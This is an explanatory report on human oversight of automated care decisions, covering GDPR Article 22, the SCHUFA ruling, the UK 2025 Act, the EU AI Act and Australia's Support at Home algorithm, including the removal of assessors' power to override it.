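# Human oversight of automated decisions in aged care and health care

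## Automated decisions in care and the people who oversee them

Hospitals, aged care services, councils and insurers use software to help decide who receives care, what care they receive and what goes into their records. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or effectively makes, using either fixed rules or a model that learned its rules from data. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is given the job of monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a harder test than whether a person was present.

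Much of this software never issues a decision by itself. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts Australia's federal laws, and its *Automated decision making* (2025) covers systems that only recommend a decision, summarise a file for an official or gather facts by matching data. This broad scope is sensible because an official who signs a decision may know nothing about the case beyond a score or summary that software produced.

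### Three kinds of decision

Allocation decisions determine how much care a person gets and when. They include setting a person's funding level, assigning a place in a queue and approving a treatment for insurance cover. An English council makes an allocation decision when it uses a formula to convert an assessment of an older man's needs into a budget for his care.

Clinical decisions concern diagnosis and treatment. Software contributes to them through triage, risk alerts, dosing and image reading. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a tool checks a head CT scan for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor then interprets the scan and decides what to do.

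Records and administration include notes, summaries and staff rosters. For instance, a social worker records a conversation with a client, and a transcription tool drafts the case note. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied such tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland through 39 interviews with social workers and managers. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that the tools also draft statutory assessments, on which councils base later decisions.

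That makes the clerical category riskier than it looks. Researchers at the London School of Economics compared how language models describe men and women in case notes. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that the models more often left out similar needs, or described them as milder, when the client was a woman. Nobody outside the councils knows exactly which models they use, so the finding does not show that any particular council's tool is biased. It does show how a summary could lower someone's funding before any allocation software has run.

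### One decision from start to finish

In England, a personal budget is the amount a council will make available to meet a person's care needs under the Care Act 2014. It is a good example because several councils have publicly described the steps involved.

An automated care decision begins with data, which an assessor collects by talking to the person and recording what she can and cannot do. The person can correct an answer, and the assessor can ask again about a doubtful one, but the form limits them both. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints body, warns in *Automated Decision Making* (2025) that narrow questions and labels can favour one type of response. A decision may then go ahead on too little information without anyone noticing.

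A back-office team often runs the algorithm, according to *Assessment*, a guide from Think Local Act Personal, an English partnership that promotes personalised care. The output is an indicative budget, which Southampton City Council's *Setting an indicative budget* describes as a "ball-park" figure. The algorithm applies rules and prices that people chose beforehand, and nobody needs to exercise judgment about the individual at this stage.

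Staff and the client then see the figure and use it to plan the care, and the planning can change it. Southampton warns that the final amount may be more or less than the estimate, as does Somerset Council's *Personal Budgets*. This is probably the best time for a person to intervene, because the client can explain a need that the form missed and no care yet depends on the result.

The decision takes effect when the council signs off the plan and the budget. Whoever signs has a last chance to stop it, but may consider more than the client's needs. Under the Department of Health and Social Care's *Care and support statutory guidance*, a council may take its own finances into account when deciding how to meet an eligible need, but not when deciding whether to meet it.

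The council must also tell the person the result and be able to account for it. *The personal budget*, tri.x's practice manual for council staff, says that a council that uses a formula must still explain in an accessible way how it calculated the budget. This can be difficult because the formula is often commercially sensitive and hard for the client to follow. The Care Act provides for a system of appeals against such decisions, but the government said in an update to its guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Care Act 2014*, that the system was still under review.

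Think Local Act Personal attributes many of the problems with these formulas to councils wanting an accurate and affordable answer every time, when the formulas were meant to give people an early figure to plan with. The figure is a recommendation as long as planning can change it. If staff treat it as final, the software has in effect made the decision, even though people still carry out nearly every step.

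### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, and "on the loop" when the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts two arrangements at adjacent levels: a computer that carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and a computer that allows the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between them, because a decision that needs approval stops if the human does nothing, whereas one that is only subject to veto goes ahead. In a short-staffed service, a backlog of approvals will soon leave people waiting, and under a veto system errors will stand because no one reviewed the decisions in time.

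The council must sign off before a decision takes effect, whereas an early-warning system in intensive care monitors patients and raises alerts without anyone's approval. A clinician can override the system's priorities, adjust its alarm thresholds or call senior staff when it misses a pattern. Timing also matters, because someone who can intervene before an output takes effect can protect that patient from an error. A weekly review of the logs can change only how the system handles later cases, unless the organisation also reopens old ones. People can also set limits in advance on what the system may do and revise them with experience.

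Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and in a position to monitor operations and to intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They disagree that a gate gives the stronger protection because a human handles every case. A clerk who has to click "approve" on each funding result is part of the process, and clicking gives her neither the preparation nor the distance to judge it. If she rubber-stamps results, approving them without a real examination, there is no oversight even though a human is in the loop. She also sees only one file at a time, and Gaube and colleagues point out that unfairness between groups of patients may show only across many decisions.

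Some of this is true by definition, because Baum and Laux include an outside position in their concept of an overseer. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether approvers do worse. A radiologist who reads every scan carefully and rejects the false alarms surely prevents harm. Their account has room for her, since it allows one person to hold both roles, but they treat the combination as a problem to design around. The person who runs a process has less critical distance from it and is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong.

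Their main remedy is to add overseers at other levels. In the head-scan example of Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist corrects an individual patient's report, a clinical safety officer watches the trend in false positives and missed findings, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather stop describing oversight in terms of loops. A robot's control loop carries information from sensors and sends instructions back to motors, and they find no such return path in an ordinary decision system. Their larger objection is that "human in the loop" suggests safety without evidence that the human has any effect. They would instead ask who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention changes anything. Their criticism seems right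 when the phrase is used to reassure, but the phrase is still useful for describing what happens when the human does nothing.

### Override, escalation and later review

A person who disagrees with a result may have any of several powers, which accounts of oversight often fail to distinguish. Overriding means replacing the system's result on the reviewer's own authority, as the radiologist does when she rewrites the report. Escalating means referring a disputed result to someone else who can change it. A later review reopens a decision that has already taken effect, often at the affected person's request.

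The powers to override, escalate and later review a decision place the burden on different people. Overriding takes some of the reviewer's time and perhaps an explanation. Escalating takes more effort, since the reviewer must make a case to someone who has not met the patient, and the outcome depends on that person. In a later review, the burden tends to fall on the patient or family, who must learn that something went wrong, object to it, and live with the result in the meantime.

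An organisation can therefore give overseers one power and withhold another. Assessors who use Australia's home care algorithm cannot change its result, but they can refer it to the health department under a procedure the government announced in July 2026, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

Gaube and colleagues add that, besides formal permission, a reviewer needs the skill to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation and the willingness to act. The intervention also has to be feasible in the time available. For example, a hospital could let every nurse dismiss alerts, but most of them might still be unable to tell which alerts to dismiss.

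### Why fixed rules need oversight too

Laura Davy, a public policy researcher at the Australian National University, argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the ethical questions about an automated system are whether affected people can see how it works, whether professionals can use their judgment, and whether anyone is accountable for the result. A rules-based algorithm, which applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data, can fail on all three. Davy considers the distinction between rules and learning "beside the point", though agencies sometimes offer it as reassurance.

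The Commonwealth Ombudsman likewise applies one set of principles to everything from a payment formula to machine learning. Its guide describes several ways written rules can go wrong. Programmers may misread the legislation, or work from a policy that nobody updated after the law changed. The data may be inaccurate. The law may also let an official decide how much weight to give a person's circumstances, and a fixed rule would remove that discretion. The Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate discretion until they have independent legal advice.

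Written rules have the advantage that people can read them. The Ombudsman suggests that agencies label each rule with the section of the Act it came from, so that a checker can compare the two. A learned model has no comparable list of rules, and its accuracy may drift as the patients or the equipment change, so its overseer needs more statistical evidence. Written rules lose their advantage if nobody outside the supplier may read them, which has been a problem with English councils' formulas.

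### Who answers for the system, and what is particular to care

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. European law distinguishes it from the "provider", which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The term "provider" can be confusing in aged care, where it normally means the organisation that looks after people, which is usually the deployer.

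Care organisations already have clinical governance, the arrangements that make their boards, managers and clinicians accountable for the safety and quality of care. *National Model for Clinical Governance* (Buchan, Chiappini and colleagues, 2026) expressly extends these arrangements to decision-making supported by artificial intelligence. The model is for hospitals and other acute services, but Australian aged care services that provide clinical care must also have a clinical governance framework, according to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *About clinical governance*.

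This arrangement is under more strain in aged care. Clients usually have greater and more complex health needs than the general population, according to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Clinical care*, and visiting practitioners provide part of their clinical care. A risk alert may therefore sound when no clinician is in the building to interpret it. The governing body is also accountable for the care that visiting practitioners provide, according to *Clinical governance role and significance* (2023) from ARIIA, an Australian aged care research organisation.

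The people affected are also less able than most to catch a mistake themselves. Someone with dementia may not remember what she told the assessor, let alone dispute how software scored it. English councils must provide an independent advocate for a person who has substantial difficulty taking part in planning and has no family or friends able to help. The advocate is in effect another person who can act on the decision, and for some clients the only one who represents their interests.

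Public budgets for care are limited, so a correction in one person's favour may compete with someone else's claim, and managers have a reason to dislike frequent overrides. Waiting also does harm, and a referral that takes weeks may reach the right answer too late for the person it concerns. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospital. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, from a news aggregator, reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of home care at the end of June 2026, and gives a figure of more than 6,400 deaths in the queue. Many people in that queue are very old, and the figure does not show how many would have lived longer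 with prompt care.

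## When the law counts a human as having decided

Suppose a council's software turns an older woman's needs assessment into a score, and the score into 14 hours of home care a week. A council officer opens the file and confirms the figure. The electronic record is the same whether the officer studied the assessment or clicked through forty files in a morning, so a legal test based only on whether a person approved the hours would treat both cases alike. Under European and British data protection law, the test is whether the officer made a real contribution to the decision. The EU's AI Act deals with what the officer is able to do about a bad result, and Australian law often does not require an officer to be involved at all.

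### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers points formulas as well as machine learning. A decision that sets someone's entitlement to publicly funded care clearly has such effects.

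The woman does not have to invoke this right, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition. An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The care-hours score uses the woman's diagnoses and memory loss, so a council with neither basis may use it only if the officer really takes part in the decision.

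European regulators have joint guidelines on what counts as human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), restates the main criteria. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for instance by having someone routinely apply automated results without influencing them.

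The officer has authority if she can change 14 hours to 20 herself. If she can only send a disputed file to a manager, the manager holds the authority, and the council would have to show that the manager looks at the files. Competence includes knowing what the score leaves out, such as help at night if the questionnaire doesn't cover it. She also cannot consider all the relevant data if her screen shows only the score and the hours.

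*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. It is also much easier to document that someone has authority than to show that they can use it. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person does not by itself lead to better outcomes. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes one of its examples, in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications but often could not do so effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. The council's officer is in much the same position if the council itself set the target of forty files before lunch.

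A mistake about this can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### When the score is itself the decision

The regulators assume in their criteria that the decision happens when the officer acts. The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it may happen earlier. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

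The Court considered three conditions, all of which must be met for Article 22 to apply. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did, because it was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. On this point the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, SCHUFA had itself made an automated decision by producing it.

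The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it.

As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if its recipients gave it little weight. This makes the ruling awkward to apply in advance, because the maker of a score may not know how customers use it.

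The care-hours example is closest to SCHUFA if a regional agency calculates the score and a separate council grants the care. If the score settles the hours in almost every case, the agency has made an automated decision and needs a legal basis for it, no matter how senior the council's officer is. The ruling is less clearly relevant when the council runs the software itself. The Court's reasoning about a score that plays a "determining role" could still apply, but the gap it wanted to close arose because the agency and the lender were different organisations.

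It is also hard to tell reliance from agreement. An officer who works through each assessment and agrees with the score 97 times in 100 has an override rate of 3 per cent, and an officer who changes the hours only when a family complains can have the same rate. An "almost all cases" finding would describe both, even though the first officer decided for herself and the second mostly deferred to the software. The Court did not set a percentage or explain how to distinguish the two. A council could do so by having officers write down their own estimate in a sample of cases before they see the score.

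### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox writes that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. He describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

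Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not. A future government could therefore settle the council officer's case either way without a new Act.

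A person can enter the process at two points. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London councils, distinguishes the human review that determines whether a decision is solely automated from the human review that an organisation must provide to comply with the rules. If an officer properly considers the 14 hours before they take effect, the decision stays outside these rules. An officer who looks at them only after the woman objects is providing a safeguard, because software has already made the decision.

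The new law is stricter for care decisions than its general description suggests, because Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions that rely even partly on health data or other sensitive information. The council would need either explicit consent covering all the personal data behind the decision, or a substantial public interest ground for a decision that is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Consent is a poor basis because the woman depends on the council for help with washing and meals. Relying on legal authority looks easier because the Care Act already requires councils to set personal budgets, but it is debatable whether a duty to make a decision also authorises software to make it alone.

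The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the most detailed account of what the officer has to do. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), she should review the decision while she can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, and consider the relevant data. She also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The council should record how she was involved.

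The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. If a council checks one file in ten, only the decisions in those files have human involvement. The review must come before the council applies the result. Designing the software does not count as involvement, and neither does entering the data if the software then decides. In the ICO's example of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

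The ICO says that a system may simply apply a rule that a person has already set, as when a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A council might cite this to argue that its software makes no decision. A fixed table that converts assessment answers into hours of care also applies rules set by people, but it evaluates a person's health and abilities. That makes it much closer to another ICO example, a system that uses profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. The ICO's *What is ADM?* adds that a system can come within the rules without using AI or complex algorithms. A simple cut-off, such as refusing council funding to anyone with savings above a set amount, is harder to classify.

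Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment software only supported decisions, but that the regulator's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. A council that calls its score "indicative" could be making the same mistake.

None of this guidance is final yet. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

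A process can meet the test for human involvement and still be unlawful in other respects. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine systems that hide a prediction from the human decision-maker when the model is too uncertain about it, so the person decides without it. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, so people in those groups may face slower and less consistent decisions. Sargeant and colleagues argue that hiding predictions this way risks unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, and that showing the prediction with a warning is legally safer. They worked through hypothetical cases in consumer credit and reoffending, and they leave open whether warnings lead to better decisions.

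### What the EU AI Act requires of the overseer

The AI Act applies to systems, and most of its duties start before any particular decision is made. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not cover a fixed table that converts assessment answers into hours of care, but it would cover a model that learned from past care packages. Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between the two.

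Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. They include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A learned care-hours model fits that description. The list also covers emergency patient triage, the ranking of emergency calls, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. It does not obviously cover a private care home that uses a model to plan visits to residents who are already paying for care.

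Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, read its results correctly, guard against automation bias, reject or replace a result, and shut the system down. For the care-hours model, this would mean documentation that an officer can follow and a screen that lets her enter a different figure instead of only confirming the model's.

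Article 26 requires the deployer, here the council, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* treats these duties as going further than the GDPR, which requires meaningful participation but does not set out in its text how an organisation must prepare the participant.

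Baum and Laux think the GDPR and the AI Act require different human roles. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring someone in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can step in and correct the process. The officer's compulsory click alone satisfies neither law, since the GDPR requires real involvement and the AI Act requires the ability to stop a bad result.

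Bauer, a compliance consultant, observes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that a regulator can see that an organisation assigned someone to oversee a system and trained her, but cannot readily see whether she is capable of overriding it when it matters. Bauer calls procedure "a poor proxy" for this ability. The criticism seems fair, although a regulator could test this ability more directly by giving officers files with planted errors.

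Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this exemption in 2026 and consulted on them until 23 June. Bauer reports that under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The care-hours model would have trouble using the exemption anyway, because the Act denies it to systems that profile people.

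These duties will not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. The date for AI in products covered by Annex I, which includes medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. Until these duties start, the main rules are those in the GDPR. A council that installs a care-hours model in early 2027, for example, will have no duty under Article 26 to train the officer who confirms the model's results.

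### Australia: a decision without a human, or no decision

Australian federal law gives people no general right to a human decision. The Privacy Act has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, although it requires privacy policies to disclose some automated decisions from 10 December 2026. Whether software may make a decision depends mainly on the Act that creates the power to make it.

Several Acts expressly allow computer programs to make decisions. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the responsible department arrange for this, and treats each decision as that official's own. The Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister. The Aged Care Act 2024 also provides for automated decisions. Such provisions give the decision legal force and identify an official who answers for it, but they do not require the official to have seen the case.

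Where no such clause applies, the leading case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which the Full Federal Court decided in 2018. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. An officer entered details into a system that produced a letter from a template, stating that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office later said that he still owed a large interest charge and that nobody had decided to waive it.

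The court agreed with the tax office, two to one. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but no officer had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the idea of a decision had to change with the way agencies work, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it had presented to the public as its decision.

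In *Pintarich*, the requirement of human thought worked against the person who had relied on the letter, although it may look like a protection against rubber-stamping. Suppose the software in the care example issues a letter granting 14 hours that no officer has considered. On the majority's reasoning, the agency might later say that it never granted the hours, and the woman would have to press for a decision she thought she already had. Justice Kerr's approach would serve her better, because she cannot know what anyone in the office was thinking.

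If the officer does confirm the hours, a court can still review how she did it under ordinary administrative law. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, it can set aside a discretionary decision if the official followed a rule or policy without regard to the merits of the case. The officer who clicked through forty files did this, but the ground applies only where the law gives her discretion, and a statute that fixes the hours by formula gives her none.

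The move to reform this patchwork began with Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated income averaging to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. In 2023, the royal commission into the scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024 and asked, among other things, what safeguards agencies should have to put in place before they automate. Without a general statute, a person's protection depends on which Act covers the decision made about them.

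### Where the tests part ways

Small changes to the officer's role lead to quite different results. The table assumes that the AI Act's postponed duties have begun and that an Australian agency makes a comparable decision.

| The officer's role | EU GDPR | UK GDPR | EU AI Act | Australian federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She confirms without reading | Solely automated | Solely automated | The council is at fault if it failed to prepare or support her | Lawful if the Act lets software decide; otherwise open to challenge |
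| She reads the file but cannot change the hours | Solely automated | Solely automated | The council has not given her the necessary authority | Depends on whether the Act gives anyone a discretion |
| She reads the file, can change the hours and nearly always agrees | Probably a human decision, with some doubt after SCHUFA | Human decision | Consistent with the oversight duties | Human decision |
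| She confirms a result from a fixed points table | Same test as for a learned model | Same test, if the table evaluates the person | Probably outside the Act | No general distinction |

Data protection law is, in principle, the best of these for catching an officer who does not read, but the regulator would need evidence, such as how long she kept each file open or whether she opened the assessment at all. The AI Act is better suited to catching a badly prepared officer before she has harmed anyone. But a well-trained officer with full authority may stop paying attention even if the council met every requirement of Article 26 when it appointed her.

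Under all four, the work of the assessor who visited the woman at home counts for little. She chose how to ask about falls, noticed the unopened post and decided whether "needs some help" was a fair answer, and her choices may have affected the hours more than anything the officer did later. Under the ICO's draft, entering data for software to process does not count as meaningful involvement in the decision. A care service can therefore employ skilled assessors who use judgment throughout a long interview and still leave the decision to the software, if nobody has the power to change the result afterwards.

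## The power to override in Australia's home care assessments

Since Australia's home care program, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025, assessors have interviewed older people and recorded their answers, and software has then decided how much funding each person gets and how urgently. Assessors cannot replace a result they think is wrong for the person. At the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people were on ongoing packages, according to Head Topics.

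Officials and critics often mean different powers when they talk about "override". The health department tells the public that its head can always override an incorrect result. Assessors have an override function on their screens. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the software's decisions. These statements are compatible, but the differences between them affect the older person's position.

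### From interview to funding level

The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a questionnaire with software that calculates a result. The IAT contains 11 clinically validated tests and scales, and the assessor uses those relevant to the person's condition. A classification algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight levels of ongoing home support. It can also place them in a separate scheme, the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or classify them as ineligible for ongoing support.

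The criteria for each level are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, made under the Aged Care Act 2024. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a collection of internal papers, describes three layers in the algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, the second how well her needs are already being met, and the third "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of others with similar needs.

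Suppose two women both need help to shower. One lives with a daughter who helps her every morning, and the other lives alone, so the second layer distinguishes them. If the woman who lives alone is also losing her memory, the third layer may raise her level further.

ANAO, the national audit office, calls this a rules-based algorithm. The department told a reporter that it was "not aware of AI being used" to conduct assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. That is a fair account of how the software runs, but a less accurate one of how it was built. In an October 2025 email, an official wrote that the third layer consists of regression equations and that the Rules do not specify them. Regression is a statistical method for estimating from data how much weight to give each factor. People wrote the criteria in the first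 two layers, but the weights in the third presumably came from past assessments.

The same official wrote that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could scrutinise it. A year later, on 6 October 2026, the department published information about the classification algorithm. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. Reproducing results is a good test because anyone who can recalculate a person's level can also find out which answer lowered it.

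Another algorithm sets a person's priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Although one complaint cannot show how often this happens, it does show that a correct funding level is of little use if the priority is wrong, since the person's condition may have changed by the time the funding arrives.

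### What one level is worth

Home care funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an analysis in the Hindustan Times. Placing someone one level too high or too low changes their funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

Suppose a man's needs fit level 2, but the algorithm puts him in level 1. He gets $10,731 a year instead of about $16,000, which is a third less. If an hour of help costs, for illustration, $100, he loses about an hour of help a week. A man who belongs in level 8 but is put in level 7 loses nearly four hours a week, or about a quarter of his funding.

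The program allocates money quarterly (GEN Aged Care Data, *Support at Home Program*), so the man at the top of the scale loses about $5,000 every three months until someone corrects the error. The Act allows the rules to backdate a new level (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), but a backdated budget cannot replace the showers he missed or undo any fall he had while trying to manage alone.

The algorithm can also put someone a level too high, which gives her money that the government could have spent on a person still in the queue. She has no reason to complain, so complaints will reveal few of these errors.

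### What the Act lets people change

Under section 76 of the Act, an assessor must normally use the assessment tool that the rules prescribe. Under section 77, the assessor reports the person's result on each relevant item. Section 78 then requires the System Governor, who is the head of the health department, to establish the person's level "in accordance with any criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". Section 78 does not require the System Governor to consider whether the level suits the person.

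Section 582 allows the System Governor to arrange for software to take administrative actions, and section 583 provides for a public statement of what those arrangements cover. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* lists classification decisions under section 78, priority decisions under section 86, and the allocation of places and the order of allocation under sections 92 and 93. Software can therefore determine how much funding an older person gets, how urgent their case is and when their turn comes. The assessment delegate, a person who exercises powers delegated by the System Governor, still approves access to services under section 65 and reviews the assessor's work.

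The department has described this arrangement inconsistently. In an email of 14 October 2025, officials wrote that assessment delegates decide the levels, using the information in the IAT. According to the published statement, the algorithm decides the levels for ongoing home support, and delegates decide only certain others. In the email's account, a delegate makes the decision but must copy the algorithm's answer, whereas in the published account no person makes it. The woman gets the same hours either way, but a lawyer challenging the decision would need to know who made it.

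Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports Anderson's view that the department did not understand, and perhaps still does not understand, "key components of the legal framework" it created. The change between these two accounts makes the criticism easier to believe.

*Automating administrative processes*, a guide for the public from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, states that the System Governor is responsible for what the software does, must take reasonable steps to ensure that it acts validly, and can always override an incorrect result. The guide gives this power to the head of the department. Authority over automation can be delegated only to senior executives and the heads of other agencies, who do not normally meet the older person. The Ombudsman's finding concerns assessors, so it does not contradict the guide.

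The meaning of "incorrect" is harder to decide. If the rules put a woman in level 5 and a programming fault produces level 4, the result is incorrect on any reading. The result is also incorrect if the assessor recorded that she walks unaided when she needs a frame. For that kind of error, the department's procedure requires a delegate to request a correction within 42 days of the original decision.

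But suppose the answers are accurate, the software applies the rules correctly and the result is level 3, yet an experienced nurse who has seen the woman's kitchen, stairs and medicine cabinet thinks she cannot live safely on it. On the department's reading of the law, level 3 is probably still the correct result. Its October 2025 talking points describe section 81-10 as prescriptive and rule out recommending or approving an ongoing level that differs from the IAT's. This restriction would bind the System Governor as well as the assessor, because both get their power to set a level from section 78. The promise in the guide would then cover malfunctions and factual mistakes, but not cases like this one, which worry critics most.

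A lawyer could read the Act more broadly and argue that, given its rights-based premise, a level that leaves someone unsafe is incorrect. The words "must" and "in accordance with" make this argument difficult. The government does not seem to have relied on it, since its minister later spoke of new legislation to let the System Governor consider disputed results.

The department's reading also has a weakness. If the regression equations are not in the Rules, it is less obvious that the Rules allow only one answer. In addition, the Act as passed in 2024 expressly provides for compounding factors only in residential care, where it mentions a scientific population study as their basis. For home support, the third layer apparently must rest on a general power to prescribe criteria, methods or procedures. That power may well be sufficient, but a department that tells assessors they have no choice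 under the law should be able to show where the law contains the whole formula.

An older person who disagrees can ask for reconsideration within 28 days of receiving the notice, or apply for a reassessment if she thinks a different level is right. Both involve another classification assessment, in which a second assessor may record different answers but the same formula applies. She may also have to argue without knowing what went wrong, because section 79 does not require the notice of her level to include reasons.

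### How assessors lost the power

The government decided to remove the assessors' power well before the program began. Senators heard that it made the decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024 (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). Yet HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that assessors had been told they would be able to apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results. If both accounts are right, assessors expected to have a power that the government had already decided to remove.

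The department scheduled the new edition of its assessment manual for release on 31 October 2025, the day before the program started. Under the change, assessors could override the IAT's result only to recommend residential care or a short-term pathway, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care after hospital. They were not to use the override to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. Officials described the change as a clarification, but one of the questions they expected began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

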